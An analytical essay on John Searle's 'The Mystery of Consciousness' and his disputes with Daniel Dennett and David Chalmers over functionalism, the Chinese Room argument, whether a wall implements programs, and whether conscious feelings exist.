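# Searle's Exchanges with Dennett and Chalmers in The Mystery of Consciousness

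## The book, its authors and the views they defended

In *The Mystery of Consciousness* (1997), the American philosopher John Searle reviews six writers' theories of consciousness, presents his own, and reprints his exchanges with two of the six, the philosophers Daniel Dennett and David Chalmers. Searle uses "consciousness" to mean the states of feeling and awareness that begin when a person wakes from a dreamless sleep and continue until the person falls asleep again, goes into a coma or dies. He counts dreams as a form of consciousness. He wants to know how processes in the brain cause these states, and he calls this the most important problem in the biological sciences. Dennett does not think states of quite this kind exist. Chalmers agrees with Searle that they do, but holds that they are not physical. He also holds that a brain has them because of the way its parts work together, and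 that silicon chips could copy this organization.

### From essays to book

The book's chapters began as review essays in *The New York Review of Books*. In the first part of the essay *The Mystery of Consciousness* (1995), published on November 2, 1995, Searle stated his own position and reviewed the biologist Francis Crick and the mathematician Roger Penrose. In the second part, published on November 16, he reviewed the neurobiologist Gerald Edelman, Dennett, and Israel Rosenfield, whose book consists mostly of case histories of brain damage. The magazine printed Dennett's letter of protest with Searle's reply on December 21, 1995. Searle's essay on Chalmers, *Consciousness & the Philosophers* (1997), appeared on March 6, 1997, and the magazine printed Chalmers's letter and Searle's answer on May 15.

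For the book, Searle added a conclusion to match the opening chapter on his own view and changed the order of the authors he discusses. In the preface, partly reproduced on Serendip's *Mystery of Consciousness* (1999), a web page from a college seminar, he says he expanded and revised "some of the original essays" and tried to unify the whole. The students' comments on the same page put Crick in chapter 2, Edelman in chapter 3 and Penrose in chapter 4; Dennett, Chalmers and Rosenfield follow. Anthony Freeman, who reviewed the book in Times Higher Education's *Minding mindlessness* (1998), noted that it prints the replies of Dennett and Chalmers next to the chapters they answer, with Searle's rejoinders. The catalog entry for the London edition of *The Mystery of Consciousness* (1998) includes the exchanges in the title and gives Dennett's dates as 1942 to 2024.

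The extent of Searle's revisions is easiest to see in the chapter on Dennett, which Smith reproduces in *John Searle and Daniel Dennett on Consciousness*. Searle kept most of the 1995 text word for word. He wrote a new opening, which ties Dennett to behaviorism and to the doctrine that nothing exists unless science can verify it. He also explained at some length how artificial neural networks operate, and corrected the place of Van Gogh's death from the south of France to Auvers-sur-Oise. The most important addition to the argument is a paragraph on artificial brains, in which Searle allows that a machine with a chemistry quite unlike the brain's might one day be conscious.

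### Functionalism, strong AI and weak AI

Much of what Searle attacks in the book grew out of functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its causes and effects, not by what it is made of. Searle explains functionalism fairly in his essay on Chalmers, using a single example, the belief that it is raining.

Behaviorists such as Gilbert Ryle and Carl Hempel held that believing it is raining just is behaving, or being disposed to behave, in certain ways, such as putting on a raincoat or taking an umbrella. Searle finds this view implausible and raises two other objections. First, people ordinarily suppose that the belief causes the behavior, which it cannot do if it is the behavior. Second, the analysis is circular. Someone who believes it is raining will take an umbrella only if he also wants to stay dry, and wanting to stay dry will make him take one only if he believes that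 umbrellas keep off rain. The next proposal, which Searle credits to J. J. C. Smart and others, was that mental states are brain states. This allows beliefs to cause behavior, but it seems to rule out minds in machines or in creatures from other planets with a different chemistry.

Functionalists, among them Hilary Putnam and David Lewis, still defined mental states by their causes and effects but no longer insisted that they be states of a brain. A clock is a clock because it tells the time, whether it has springs or quartz inside. In the same way, on this view, the belief that it is raining is whatever state of a system results from looking out of the window at falling rain and, together with a desire not to get wet, leads to carrying an umbrella. The desire is likewise defined by its own causes and effects. The belief may be a set of neuron firings in a person, a set of voltage levels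 in a computer or, in Searle's example, "green slime in a Martian". Functionalists call the whole pattern of causes and effects, from input through inner states to output, the functional organization of the system. Nothing in the pattern is assumed to be mental beforehand, because on this theory having the right causes and effects is all there is to being a belief.

A computer program looks like an example of functional organization, since the same program can run on very different hardware. This motivates the view that Searle named strong AI, which holds that the brain is a computer, the mind is a program running on it, and any other machine with the right program would literally have a mind too. Strong AI is narrower than functionalism, because one can define mental states by their causes and effects without supposing that the pattern they form is a program. Searle rejects both. He accepts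 weak AI, the use of computers to simulate the mind in the way they simulate weather patterns or the flow of money in an economy. Edelman's group did this with Darwin III, a simulated robot that learns to sort what it perceives into categories. (Penrose, alone among the six, thinks that even simulation of the mind is impossible.) Searle remarks that a simulated explosion is not an explosion, and he thinks that simulated mental states are likewise not mental states.

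### The Chinese Room

That remark does not by itself refute strong AI, since a simulated calculation is a real calculation, and thinking might be more like calculating than like exploding. Searle's actual argument relies on a thought experiment, the Chinese Room, which he first published in the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* in 1980.

Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines that he is locked in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a rule book. People outside pass in small bunches of symbols. He follows the book's instructions for handling them and passes other bunches back. The symbols he receives are questions in Chinese, and the ones he returns are answers. The rule book is the program, the boxes are the database, and Searle is the computer. He is running a program for answering questions in Chinese, but he still does not understand a word of it. He reasons that if running the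 program does not give him an understanding of Chinese, it cannot by itself give one to any other computer, because no computer has anything that he lacks.

The argument Searle builds on this has three premises:

1. Programs are syntactical. They consist of rules for handling symbols, and the rules take account only of the symbols' form.
2. Minds have semantic contents. A person thinking in English knows what the words mean.
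3. Syntax is neither the same as semantics nor, by itself, sufficient for it.

From these premises, Searle concludes that running a program is not enough to have a mind. The story of the room is meant to support the claim that syntax does not suffice for semantics, by describing a case in which all the syntax is present but, in Searle's view, there is no understanding. The argument therefore depends on whether the man in the room is the right place to look for understanding, and whether a running program is still nothing but syntax. By 1995 Searle could count more than a hundred published attacks on the argument. Dennett, who wrote several of them, maintains that all three premises are false when read in the way the argument requires.

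Searle uses the Chinese Room to argue that a program does not guarantee mental contents of any kind, conscious or otherwise. In a letter to *The New York Review of Books*, answering a March 1990 review by the biologist John Maynard Smith, he denied having shown that a computer cannot be conscious. A machine that runs a program also has physical properties of its own, and the Chinese Room leaves open what those might cause. Searle sometimes overstates his conclusion, as in the first of the 1995 essays, where he writes that "programs are not minds", which sounds like a claim about computers themselves.

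### Biological naturalism

If the program does not produce a mind, something else about the brain must. Searle calls his view biological naturalism. It holds that consciousness is caused by brain processes, which as far as anyone knows occur at the level of neurons and synapses, and that it is itself a feature of the brain at a higher level than the neurons. Searle puts consciousness in the same class as digestion and photosynthesis.

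To many philosophers the two parts seem to conflict. They reason that a cause is distinct from its effect, so if the brain causes consciousness, the two must be separate things, which is dualism. Searle replies that this assumes every cause is an event that comes before its effect, as a shooting comes before a death. He offers the liquidity of water as a counterexample. The behavior of the H₂O molecules explains it, though no single molecule is liquid, and it is a feature of the water rather than a further thing that the molecules give off. He says that neuron firings cause consciousness in the same way, and that consciousness is a feature of the brain as a whole, though no single neuron has it.

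In his review, Freeman accuses Searle of inconsistency for saying both that consciousness exists only when someone experiences it and that it is a real feature of the world, independent of observers. I think the charge relies on two meanings of "observer", and readers can see this without agreeing with Searle's theory.

An object is a thermostat only for someone who uses or interprets it as one. A pain needs a subject to feel it, but it isn't observer-relative in the way a thermostat is, because nobody outside has to interpret it as a pain.

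The comparison with water has a more serious limit. Searle holds that science could in principle completely explain how neuron firings cause pain, and that the pain would still not be the same thing as the firings. With water, once we know how the molecules behave, no further fact about liquidity remains. The example shows how a thing can have a feature that its own parts cause, which Searle needs to answer the charge of dualism. But it does not support his claim that consciousness, unlike liquidity, is irreducible, and Chalmers presses him on that point.

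### What else could be conscious

Maynard Smith had thought Searle believed that a computer could not be conscious because it is made of transistors rather than neurons. Many readers have made the same mistake. Searle holds that brains cause consciousness, so anything else that causes it must have causal powers at least equal to the minimum that human and animal brains need to cause it. He leaves open what material could have these powers, and mentions silicon chips and vacuum tubes in the essay on Chalmers. He told Maynard Smith that airplanes do not need feathers, but they do need to share with birds the power to overcome gravity.

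He denies that a copy of the brain's formal pattern must have that power. Cocaine, he writes in the same letter, acts on the brain by interfering with the uptake of a neurotransmitter at certain synapses. Suppose someone arranges beer cans to match the synapses and bombards them with ping-pong balls to match the neurotransmitter. However accurate the match, no neurobiologist would conclude that the beer cans must be feeling a cocaine high. The example is effective against anyone who thinks the pattern obviously suffices, but it relies on the reader's sense of what is absurd, which a convinced functionalist will not share.

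Searle says that the condition of equal causal powers is a tautology, so it cannot be used to identify which machines meet it. Maynard Smith asked in his reply what consciousness depends on, if it depends neither on what the units are nor on how they are arranged. Searle answered in 1997, as he had in 1990, that neurobiologists will have to find out. He expects the first explanations to involve synapses and ion channels, and thinks that more general principles, independent of the biology, might come later.

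### Dennett and Chalmers

Searle thinks anyone drawn to functionalism must either give up the theory and accept that consciousness is irreducible, or keep the theory and deny this. He presents Dennett as having kept the theory and Chalmers as trying to avoid the choice.

In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), Dennett treats human consciousness as a kind of virtual machine in the brain. A virtual machine is a computer that exists only as a pattern in the workings of another computer, such as one simulating a machine of a different design. The brain does many things at once, but Dennett argues that the virtual machine works more like an ordinary computer, one step at a time. He also holds that it consists largely of the effects of memes, which are ideas, tunes and habits that people pick up from each other. Searle classes this as a version of strong AI. Dennett accepts the label, and in his 1995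 letter he counts himself among the hundreds of people doing strong AI, but he objects to Searle's further charge that such a theory leaves out the feelings it should explain.

In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), Chalmers combines functionalism with property dualism, the view that there is one kind of substance but conscious properties are not physical. He explains things like learning and the control of behavior in functional terms, but argues that no functional explanation can account for experience. He also holds that, by a law of nature, any two systems with the same functional organization have the same experiences, whether they consist of neurons, silicon chips or the population of China. He calls this combination nonreductive functionalism. Searle and Chalmers agree that consciousness is irreducible and that a machine could have it. Chalmers thinks the right functional organization would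 be enough, but Searle thinks the machine would need the brain's power to cause consciousness, whatever that turns out to be.

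## Dennett's case against the Chinese Room, and whether computation is in the machine

In his November 1995 essay, Searle asked why Dennett had never told his readers which premise of the Chinese Room argument he rejects: that programs are syntactical, that minds have semantic contents, or that syntax is not enough for semantics. Searle thought Dennett really objected to the claim that minds have semantic contents, and avoided the argument so he wouldn't have to admit it. Dennett replied in *The New York Review of Books* that he had quoted the whole argument in 1987 and answered it premise by premise.

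Dennett then complained of "fifteen years of disregard". He said he had published seven criticisms of Searle, though the years he listed come to eight. Searle answered by listing his replies to critics. In 1980 alone he had replied to twenty-eight, Dennett among them, and ten years later he replied to more than forty in the same journal. He had also debated the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland in *Scientific American*. The general charge that Searle ignored his critics is therefore false. But his answer mostly supports Dennett's narrower complaint that Searle had not addressed Dennett's own criticisms since 1982. No later item on the list mentions Dennett, and Searle admits that he did not consult Dennett's earlier work for the review and had not known there were seven attacks.

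### Beer cans and the systems reply

The 1982 exchange began with *The Myth of the Computer*, Searle's review in *The New York Review of Books* of *The Mind's I*, an anthology that Dennett had edited with the computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Searle starts with thirst because physiologists know something about its causes. The kidneys secrete renin, which leads to the production of angiotensin. This enters the hypothalamus and sets off neuron firings, which are a large part of what makes a person thirsty. A computer can simulate this sequence and print a request for a drink at the end. Searle then imagines the same program running on millions of old beer cans, rigged to levers and powered by windmills. Each neuron firing corresponds to one can banging against another, and at the end a can pops up with "I am thirsty" written on it.

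Searle says that strong AI implies that the cans *must* be thirsty, not just that they might be for all we know, since on that view having the right program with the right inputs and outputs is all there is to thirst. Most readers will find this hard to believe, but the example is persuasive partly because of what it leaves out. A functionalist defines thirst by its causes and effects, which include a shortage of water in the body and a tendency to go and drink. The cans have no body to run short of water, and their only output is a written message, so a functionalist can deny that they are thirsty without abandoning any part of the view. If we connect the cans to a body that needs water, and speed them up enough to control it, the functionalist does have to say that the resulting creature gets thirsty. That is still strange, but less obviously absurd than saying that a heap of cans with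 a sign is thirsty.

The review also takes up the systems reply, the objection that the whole system of man, rule book and boxes of symbols understands Chinese even though the man does not. Searle had made fun of this in 1980 as the idea that a person who doesn't understand Chinese might do so in conjunction with "bits of paper". Hofstadter and Dennett misquoted the phrase five times as "a few slips of paper" and argued that it showed how badly he had underestimated the program. Searle accused them of fabricating a quotation. In the letters that *The New York Review of Books* printed that June, Dennett apologized for the mistake, said it was inadvertent, and added that correcting it would not require changing another word of their case.

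Dennett was right that the correction does not defeat the argument. "Bits of paper" also makes the system sound like a man with some notes, so Dennett suggested imagining a man together with the Library of Congress and its staff. It is easier to believe that something that large has abilities that none of its parts has. Searle had written to him that no quantity of paper adds anything to the powers of the man's brain. Dennett replied that nobody had said it did, because the systems reply attributes the new ability to the whole system, not to the man.

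Dennett compared this with an earlier dispute over his remark that he understands English and his brain does not. Searle had found this as implausible as saying that he digests pizza but his stomach and digestive tract don't. Dennett replied by changing the verb. A stomach may digest pizza, but it doesn't eat pizza, and nobody would look for the part of a person that enjoys it. In his view, eating, enjoying and understanding belong to the whole person, so it is a mistake to conclude that a system understands nothing just because no part of it does.

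Searle answered that he had never argued that way. He accepted the distinction between levels but thought it irrelevant, because the system, like the man, has no way to attach meaning to the symbols. To show this, he imagined the man memorizing the rule book and doing all the calculations in his head, outdoors. The whole system is then inside the man. He still doesn't understand Chinese, so Searle concluded that the system doesn't either.

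This step assumes that the systems reply is false. A computer can simulate another computer, as in Dennett's virtual machines, and the simulated computer can crash while the real one keeps working normally. So what is true of the simulated machine need not be true of the real one, even though the real one contains it. A defender of the systems reply can likewise say that the man outdoors is an English speaker following memorized rules, and that his efforts carry out a second system, which answers questions in Chinese. This may be hard to believe, but the fact that the man contains the second system doesn't refute it.

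Another case in the same review makes the man's ignorance look even less decisive. The connections between a Chinese-speaking woman's neurons have broken, and a tiny, very fast demon in her head makes all the connections in the right order. Searle agrees that she would understand Chinese if this fully restored the powers of her brain. The demon presumably need not know any Chinese. So Searle accepts that a system can understand Chinese even if the agent operating it from inside does not. He denies that this helps the systems reply, because the woman still has a brain with its particular causal powers and the room has only a program. That may be the right way to distinguish the cases, but it relies on a view about brains, and we can no longer settle whether the room understands Chinese just by asking the man in it.

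None of this shows that the system understands. Searle also objected that no defender of the systems reply had explained how the symbols get their meaning. That was a fair objection in 1982, and Dennett gave his best answer to it in 1987.

### "Fast Thinking"

*Fast Thinking*, a chapter of Dennett's *The Intentional Stance* (1987), is mostly about Searle's conclusion and the importance of speed to intelligence. Dennett replies to Searle's premises in three paragraphs at the end.

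The dispute depends on the notion of intentionality, the property of being about something, as a belief about Paris or a map of Paris is. Searle distinguishes intrinsic intentionality, which a state has by itself, from derived intentionality, which depends on how people use or interpret a thing. A map is about Paris because people made it and read it that way, but in Searle's view a belief can be about Paris without anyone interpreting it.

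Dennett answers the premise that programs are purely formal by saying that it depends on what one counts as the program. Lawyers were then arguing over whether two programs that do the same things in the world are the same program, and whether one can patent a program or only copyright it. If a program includes the details of how a machine carries it out, it isn't purely formal. If one leaves out all such details, Dennett thinks not even syntax is left, only a pattern of marks "as inert as wallpaper".

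Dennett accepts that syntax is insufficient for semantics if this means a program lying unused on a shelf. But he says that when a fast enough machine *runs* the right program, its states do have derived intentionality, which he considers "the only kind of semantics there is". On this view, Searle's premise that minds have semantic contents is false as Searle means it, because minds do not have intrinsic contents either. Dennett accepts that people think about Paris, but denies that their thoughts are about Paris independently of use and history, and especially that people have conscious, privileged access to such a property.

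He refers to the preceding chapter for the argument behind this. His main example there is a drinks machine built to accept American quarters. One of its internal states registers that a quarter has gone in. Someone ships the machine to Panama, where the new owners choose it because a local coin puts it in the same state. The state now registers the Panamanian coin, though nothing inside the machine has changed. Dennett thinks human thoughts get their content in much the same way, but through natural selection instead of an owner's choice.

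The three replies come down to one disagreement. Searle would agree that the symbols in the room have derived intentionality, since people outside read them as questions and answers. He could also agree that a running program has physical properties and ask only what it has by virtue of being that program. But he cannot accept that human thoughts have only derived intentionality. So his guess in November 1995 was close to the truth, though he was wrong to suppose that Dennett had avoided stating this view, which Dennett had published eight years before.

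The dispute then depends on whether intrinsic intentionality exists, and the Chinese Room can't settle that. It contrasts the man's understanding of English with his failure to understand Chinese, and both sides accept that difference. Dennett has to explain it by the different histories and uses of the two sets of symbols in the man's life. Many philosophers doubt that natural selection can make a thought be about one thing rather than another, and Dennett himself says that in many cases there is no exact answer. But he meets, at least in outline, Searle's demand for an account of how mere form comes to have meaning.

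In 1995, after rereading the chapter, Searle said in *The New York Review of Books* that Dennett had not even seriously tried to attack the premises. This overlooks the chapter's last page. Searle's two other objections are more substantial. One answers Dennett's claim that Searle's real subject is consciousness, and that he has confused understanding with the consciousness of understanding. Searle replied that the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese, consciously or unconsciously. Dennett could ask how Searle knows this, since the man's introspection can rule out only conscious understanding. But the man also can't say in English what any of the symbols mean, and he couldn't use them to order dinner, so Searle has the stronger argument about the man. This evidence doesn't help him show that the whole system lacks understanding, because the system can explain in Chinese what the symbols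 mean.

Searle's other objection was that Dennett presupposes behaviorism by assuming that whatever behaves as if it had a mind must have one. Dennett had tried to answer this in advance in 1987. By "behavior" he means everything that outside observers can detect, including what happens inside the body, and he points out that nobody complains when a theory of hurricanes explains only what hurricanes do. This is not Ryle's behaviorism, but it still rules out a difference between minds and non-minds that outsiders could never detect. Searle's argument is meant to show that such a difference is possible, so Dennett cannot simply assume that it is not.

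### How complicated the program would have to be

In *Consciousness Explained* Dennett raised a different objection, about what readers of Searle's story imagine. He describes the room's program holding a conversation in which it gets a joke and explains why it is funny. To do this, the program would need an enormous store of knowledge about the world, the person it is talking to and its own earlier answers. Dennett (1993), in *Living on the Edge*, quotes his conclusion that the billions of actions in such a system might produce real understanding after all. Readers who have no idea whether they would, he argues, have already conceded that Searle's thought experiment works by getting us to imagine "too simple a case, an irrelevant case". The philosopher Stephen Clark had taken the conversation as an attempted proof that computers can understand, but Dennett denied that it was one.

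The book supports this with a parody. A pocket calculator doesn't understand Chinese, and any computer is just a giant calculator, so no computer could understand Chinese. This argument is obviously bad, because the difference in size and organization might matter. Dennett thinks readers of the Chinese Room make the same mistake when they picture a man with a rule book and a few boxes. He admits that his own thought experiments also steer the imagination, but says most of them are meant to help people imagine new possibilities, not to convince them that something is impossible.

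In his 1995 essay, Searle summarizes Dennett's objection as the claim that a man could not in fact carry out the steps convincingly. He replies that this hardly matters in a thought experiment. Einstein asked people to imagine a rocket traveling at 90 percent of the speed of light, and nobody refutes him by saying that we can't build one. This would be a good reply if Dennett had made that objection, but he had asked whether we can trust our judgment about what would happen if the man did carry out the steps. In Einstein's case, we can use the theory of relativity to work out what the clocks would show without relying on our reaction to the story, whereas in the Chinese Room that reaction is most of the evidence.

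The complexity objection gives a reason to distrust the feeling that nothing in the room understands, but no reason to think that something does. Searle also sometimes says that the insufficiency of syntax for semantics is a simple logical truth and the room is only a reminder of it. On that view, complexity would make no difference. But a reminder does little to persuade someone who denies the principle, and Dennett denies that it holds for running programs.

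Dennett returned to the Chinese Room in *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking* (2013), calling it a "boom crutch", his term for a thought experiment that seems to help people think but misleads them. He defends the systems reply by comparing the man in the room to a computer's central processor. A laptop's processor knows nothing about chess, but it can beat the laptop's owner when it runs a chess program. The comparison shows again that a system can have abilities its parts lack. Searle never denied that a machine could play chess or answer questions in Chinese, so the comparison leaves open whether such an ability amounts to understanding.

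In the passage about Einstein, Searle remarked that no one could write a program that would fool an able speaker of any natural language. This was true in 1995 but no longer is. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had people exchange text messages with a human and an AI system at the same time for five minutes, then decide which was the human. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time when it had instructions to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang, and 36 percent of the time without that persona. The researchers repeated the test with fifteen-minute conversations, keeping Meta's Llama 3.1 and replacing GPT-4.5 with the newer GPT-5. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports that models can pass at that length too.

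Neither argument depends on this result. Searle has assumed since 1980 that the program in the room passes the test, and he uses the story to argue that passing proves nothing about understanding. Dennett needs only the possibility of such a program, which Searle grants. The study does provide a real example of a program as large as Dennett wanted readers to imagine. One of the models that passed, Llama 3.1, contains 405 billion numbers and uses nearly all of them to calculate each word or part of a word, which would take a man doing one multiplication a second roughly 13,000 years.

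### Whether computation is in the machine

Searle said in 1995 that he had a deeper argument and that Dennett ignored it. In the Chinese Room argument, Searle assumed that a computer has a syntax and argued that this doesn't give it a semantics. By 1990 he thought he had conceded too much. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (Searle 2002), a later copy of his presidential address to the American Philosophical Association, he argues that even the syntax exists only relative to someone who interprets the machine.

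Searle contrasts computers with carburetors. A carburetor can be brass or steel, but it has to produce a certain physical effect, so it can't be made of pigeons. A computer only needs states that somebody can treat as 0s and 1s, and almost anything can provide those, including pigeons. Searle concludes that the wall behind him is running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of molecular movements in it has the same structure as the program. A big enough wall would be running every program, including any that the brain runs. If so, finding out that the brain runs a program would tell us nothing about the brain. Searle considers this devastating to Dennett's theory, on which scientists could discover that consciousness is a virtual machine in the brain.

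Hilary Putnam had published a detailed argument for a similar conclusion in 1988. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) replies that Putnam's construction matches only what a program does on one occasion. To run a program, a system must also be one that *would* have entered the right states if things had gone differently. This requirement is too weak for programs that receive no input. Chalmers proves that any object containing a reliable clock and a dial that stays where someone sets it runs every such program. The requirement is easier to see with a program that takes inputs.

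Suppose a machine has two states, A and B. It changes state when it receives a 1 and stays in the same state when it receives a 0. It starts in A and receives 1, 0 and 1. Now suppose someone happens to tap a wall at 12:01 and 12:03, but not at 12:02, and we count a tap as a 1 and the absence of a tap as a 0. The wall's molecules are never in exactly the same arrangement twice, so we can call the successive arrangements w1 to w4.

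| Time | Input | State of the program | Arrangement of the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | none yet | A | w1 |
| 12:01 | 1 | B | w2 |
| 12:02 | 0 | B | w3 |
| 12:03 | 1 | A | w4 |

If we label w1 and w4 "A" and w2 and w3 "B", the wall has gone through the same states as the program. But if there had also been a tap at 12:02, the program would have gone from B to A. The wall would have gone into some arrangement other than w3, and nothing we have said makes that arrangement an A. Three inputs can come in eight sequences, and our labels cover only one. A push-button light switch matches the program on all eight, because pressing it changes its state however it got into that state.

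Someone trying to find the program in the wall could work out what would have happened in the other seven cases and label those arrangements too. This might work if the wall kept a reliable record of every tap. Chalmers therefore adds a condition for the complex programs that matter to a theory of mind. The state of such a program has many parts, and each must correspond to a separate part of the physical system, with the right causal relations among those physical parts. Very few objects meet that condition for any given program.

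Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, objects to this reliance on unrealized possibilities, arguing that what a system would have done can't affect what it experiences while running. He also defends a weaker claim than Searle's, that over a limited time any open physical system goes through the trace of a program's run. His argument is a problem for anyone who thinks that running a program is enough for consciousness, but it doesn't restore Searle's claim that the wall is running WordStar, because the wall wouldn't respond to a key press as WordStar would.

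Searle half expected this answer. He says in the address that a stricter definition of computation, which mentions the causal relations among states, could probably block the result about the wall, but he thinks the real difficulty would remain. We might discover a chair-shaped object in nature, but it would not function as a chair until someone used it as one. Likewise, we might discover a pattern in the brain that matches a program, but calling it a computation adds an interpretation. No one thinks that a nail computes how far to go into the board, although we could describe it that way. The user of an ordinary computer supplies the interpretation, but the brain has no user.

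In his last reply to Searle, in 1997, Chalmers maintained that whether a system implements a given computation is an objective fact. Searle had objected that everything has some functional organization, so the notion is empty. Chalmers answered that everything has mass too, yet we still explain the sun's gravity by how much mass it has. In the same way, a theory of mind would appeal to the particular organization of a brain, which a wall does not share.

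Chalmers has the stronger argument here, partly because of what Searle concedes. If we can discover in the brain a pattern of causes and effects that matches a program, then the pattern is there whether or not anyone interprets it. Searle may reserve the word "computation" for patterns that someone uses, but a functionalist can accept that usage and still claim that the pattern produces a mind. Dennett can restate his claim about the virtual machine in the same way. To reject it, Searle has to show that the causal pattern is not enough to produce a mind, which doesn't follow from the fact that computers need users.

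## Dennett and Searle on whether conscious feelings exist and can be studied

Before discussing Dennett's book in his November 1995 essay, Searle asks readers to pinch the skin of their left forearm. He distinguishes three effects. First, the pressure sets off neuron firings that travel from the skin up the spine to the thalamus and on to the part of the cortex that deals with touch. Second, a few hundred milliseconds later, the reader feels a mild pain. Third, the reader becomes disposed to say something like "I felt a mild pinch right here" if asked. In Searle's view, the nerve signals cause the pain and the pain causes the disposition, but the pain itself is just the unpleasant feeling. Philosophers call such felt qualities qualia. Searle finds the word misleading because every conscious state has a felt quality and so the problem of qualia is simply the problem of consciousness.

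Searle says that Dennett accepts the nerve signals and the disposition but denies the feeling. Dennett puts only "discriminative states" between the signals and the disposition. These states make a person react differently to different pressures, and Searle compares them to the states of a machine for detecting pressure. Several critics had objected that this theory can't distinguish people from zombies, beings that behave exactly as people do but feel nothing. Searle thinks these critics underestimated Dennett, because he reads Dennett as holding that we are zombies.

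### What Dennett denies

Dennett states his view most clearly in *Consciousness Explained*, in a dialogue with an imaginary critic named Otto. They discuss an optical illusion on the book's jacket, which makes people see a glowing pinkish ring that isn't there. Otto admits that there is no ring on the paper but insists that there really seems to be one. Dennett replies that Otto is wrong to think that something's really seeming pink to him is a further event, in addition to his judging that it seems pink. In Dennett's account, various parts of Otto's brain register things about the picture and together lead him to say that he sees a ring, but nothing pink and ring-shaped exists on the paper, in his brain or in his mind.

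The next chapter, *Qualia Disqualified*, compares people with a machine that has to determine whether Santa Claus's suit is a deeper red than the stripes of the American flag. The machine has stored the flag's red as 163, and its camera registers the suit as 172. It subtracts one number from the other and reports that the suit is deeper, without making a red picture inside itself. Dennett thinks a person who compares the two reds from memory does something much more complicated but not different in kind. He expects readers to object that the machine has no qualia, and he accepts that people therefore have none either, though he agrees "wholeheartedly" that there seem to be qualia.

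Dennett also tries to explain why there seem to be special phenomenal properties. Physics appears to show that colors aren't in objects, so people conclude that they must be in the mind. Dennett's *Précis of Consciousness Explained* (1993) calls the idea of such properties "an artifact of bad theorizing". This might be right about color, but it's less convincing about pain, because people don't need a theory about light to think that a pinch hurts.

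Dennett objected when people described his view as denying consciousness. The philosopher Galen Strawson described it that way in 2018 and called the denial the silliest claim ever made. Dennett replied in *'Magic, Illusions, and Zombies'* that "of course, consciousness exists", but that it isn't what most people think it is. He compared most people to cancer patients who believe they know something fundamental about their cancer because it is theirs, when they know only how it seems to them. Dennett argued that having experiences likewise does not tell us what experiences are, and that the belief that it acquaints us directly with qualia is "a philosopher's illusion". Strawson answered with Dennett's own words. Dennett had written in his 1991 book that "We're all zombies" (with a footnote warning that it would be dishonest to quote this out of context), and in a 2007 paper that "There are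 no real seemings". Strawson concluded that Dennett could say consciousness exists only because he used the word for something that a zombie has too.

Searle had made the same point in his 1995 reply, where he wrote that Dennett keeps the word "consciousness" but changes its meaning. Searle uses the word for feelings that are distinct from judging and reacting, and Dennett holds that no such feelings exist. Saying that Dennett "denies consciousness" is therefore fair if it comes with this explanation. Without it, the phrase misleadingly suggests that Dennett thinks nobody ever suffers. He thinks people do suffer, but that their suffering consists of such things as crushed hopes, with no private inner quality added.

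Searle was less careful with Dennett's letter. The intuition Dennett calls false in the letter is people's confidence that they understand what they mean by "that feeling" of pain. A person could give up this confidence and still believe in the feeling, just as a patient can have a disease and be wrong about its nature. In his reply, printed in The New York Review of Books, Searle quotes only the exclamation that follows ("How could anyone deny that!?") and treats it as a confession. Dennett's dialogue with Otto would have been better evidence.

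### Whether a feeling could be an illusion

Searle rejects the idea that science could discover that there are no pains, as it discovered that the sun doesn't really sink below the horizon. Astronomers still accept that the sun appears to go down, and they explain the appearance by the turning of the earth. But a pain, Searle argues, has no reality behind its appearance that could turn out to be different. A person who seems to herself to be having conscious experiences must really be having them, because "the existence of the appearance is the reality".

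Searle claims only that nobody can be under the illusion of having experiences without having any. He accepts that people can be wrong about the experiences they have. Someone with a phantom limb, for example, feels pain in a foot that no longer exists. Even the pain of the pinch, according to Searle, occurs in the brain's image of the body and not in the forearm, where common sense puts it.

Whether this refutes Dennett depends on what "seems" means. It can describe how something feels or looks to a person, or what the person is inclined to judge. If "it seems to me that I am in pain" reports a feeling, then the feeling exists and Searle is right. If it reports a judgment, it could be false, like any other judgment. In his reply to Dennett's letter, Searle adds the word "consciously" to the principle, so that it says that if it consciously seems to me that I am conscious, then I am. That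 is certainly true, since a conscious seeming is already a conscious state, but for the same reason it can't persuade someone who doubts that there are conscious seemings in Searle's sense.

Dennett therefore has an answer to the argument, but he also needs a reason to think that all seeming is judging. The illusion on the jacket looks like a counterexample, because readers who know how it works still see a ring even though they no longer judge that there is one. Dennett replies that they make two judgments, one about the paper and the other about the state the paper has put their brain into. This explains what they say, but it is less clear that it explains what they see. Carman (2007), in *Dennett on seeming*, calls the reduction of sensory seeming to judgment implausible. Carman accepts that the fine details of how things look are often indeterminate and hard to describe, but denies that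 this is a reason to think there is only judging.

Dennett's best evidence concerns the details of what we seem to see. Someone who walks into a room papered with portraits of Marilyn Monroe sees a wall full of sharp Marilyns. Dennett argues that the brain just concludes that the wall is covered with them, without reproducing them all for an inner spectator. In an experiment, two spots flash in turn, and people see one spot move and change color. Again, he thinks the brain needs only to judge that a spot moved. These cases count against an inner picture that contains everything we seem to see. But Searle's example is a pinch, which can hurt without any inner picture, so the wallpaper gives little reason to think that the hurting is only a judgment.

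Searle's principle also proves less than he wants. Dennett's book mentions patients who have gone blind and sincerely deny it. If "seems" means "judges", it seems to them that they see, but it would be rash to conclude that they are having visual experiences. Searle can reply that they are at least conscious of something. That is surely right, but it doesn't show how much of what people believe about their experience is true, including the belief that it has the intrinsic qualities Dennett rejects.

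### Objective methods and subjective feelings

Searle, who considers the existence of subjective feelings obvious, thinks Dennett came to deny it by confusing two meanings of "objective". A statement is epistemically objective if we can find out whether it is true without relying on anyone's attitudes or preferences. We can settle where Van Gogh died in this way, but not whether he was a better painter than Renoir. A thing is ontologically objective if it exists whether or not anyone experiences it. Mountains do, but pains exist only when someone feels them. It can therefore be an epistemically objective fact that many people have back pain, although back pain is ontologically subjective. Neurologists study pain with ordinary scientific methods and try to cure it. According to Searle, Dennett starts from the true premise that science needs objective methods, adds the false one that nothing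 exists unless such methods can verify it, and concludes that there are no subjective feelings.

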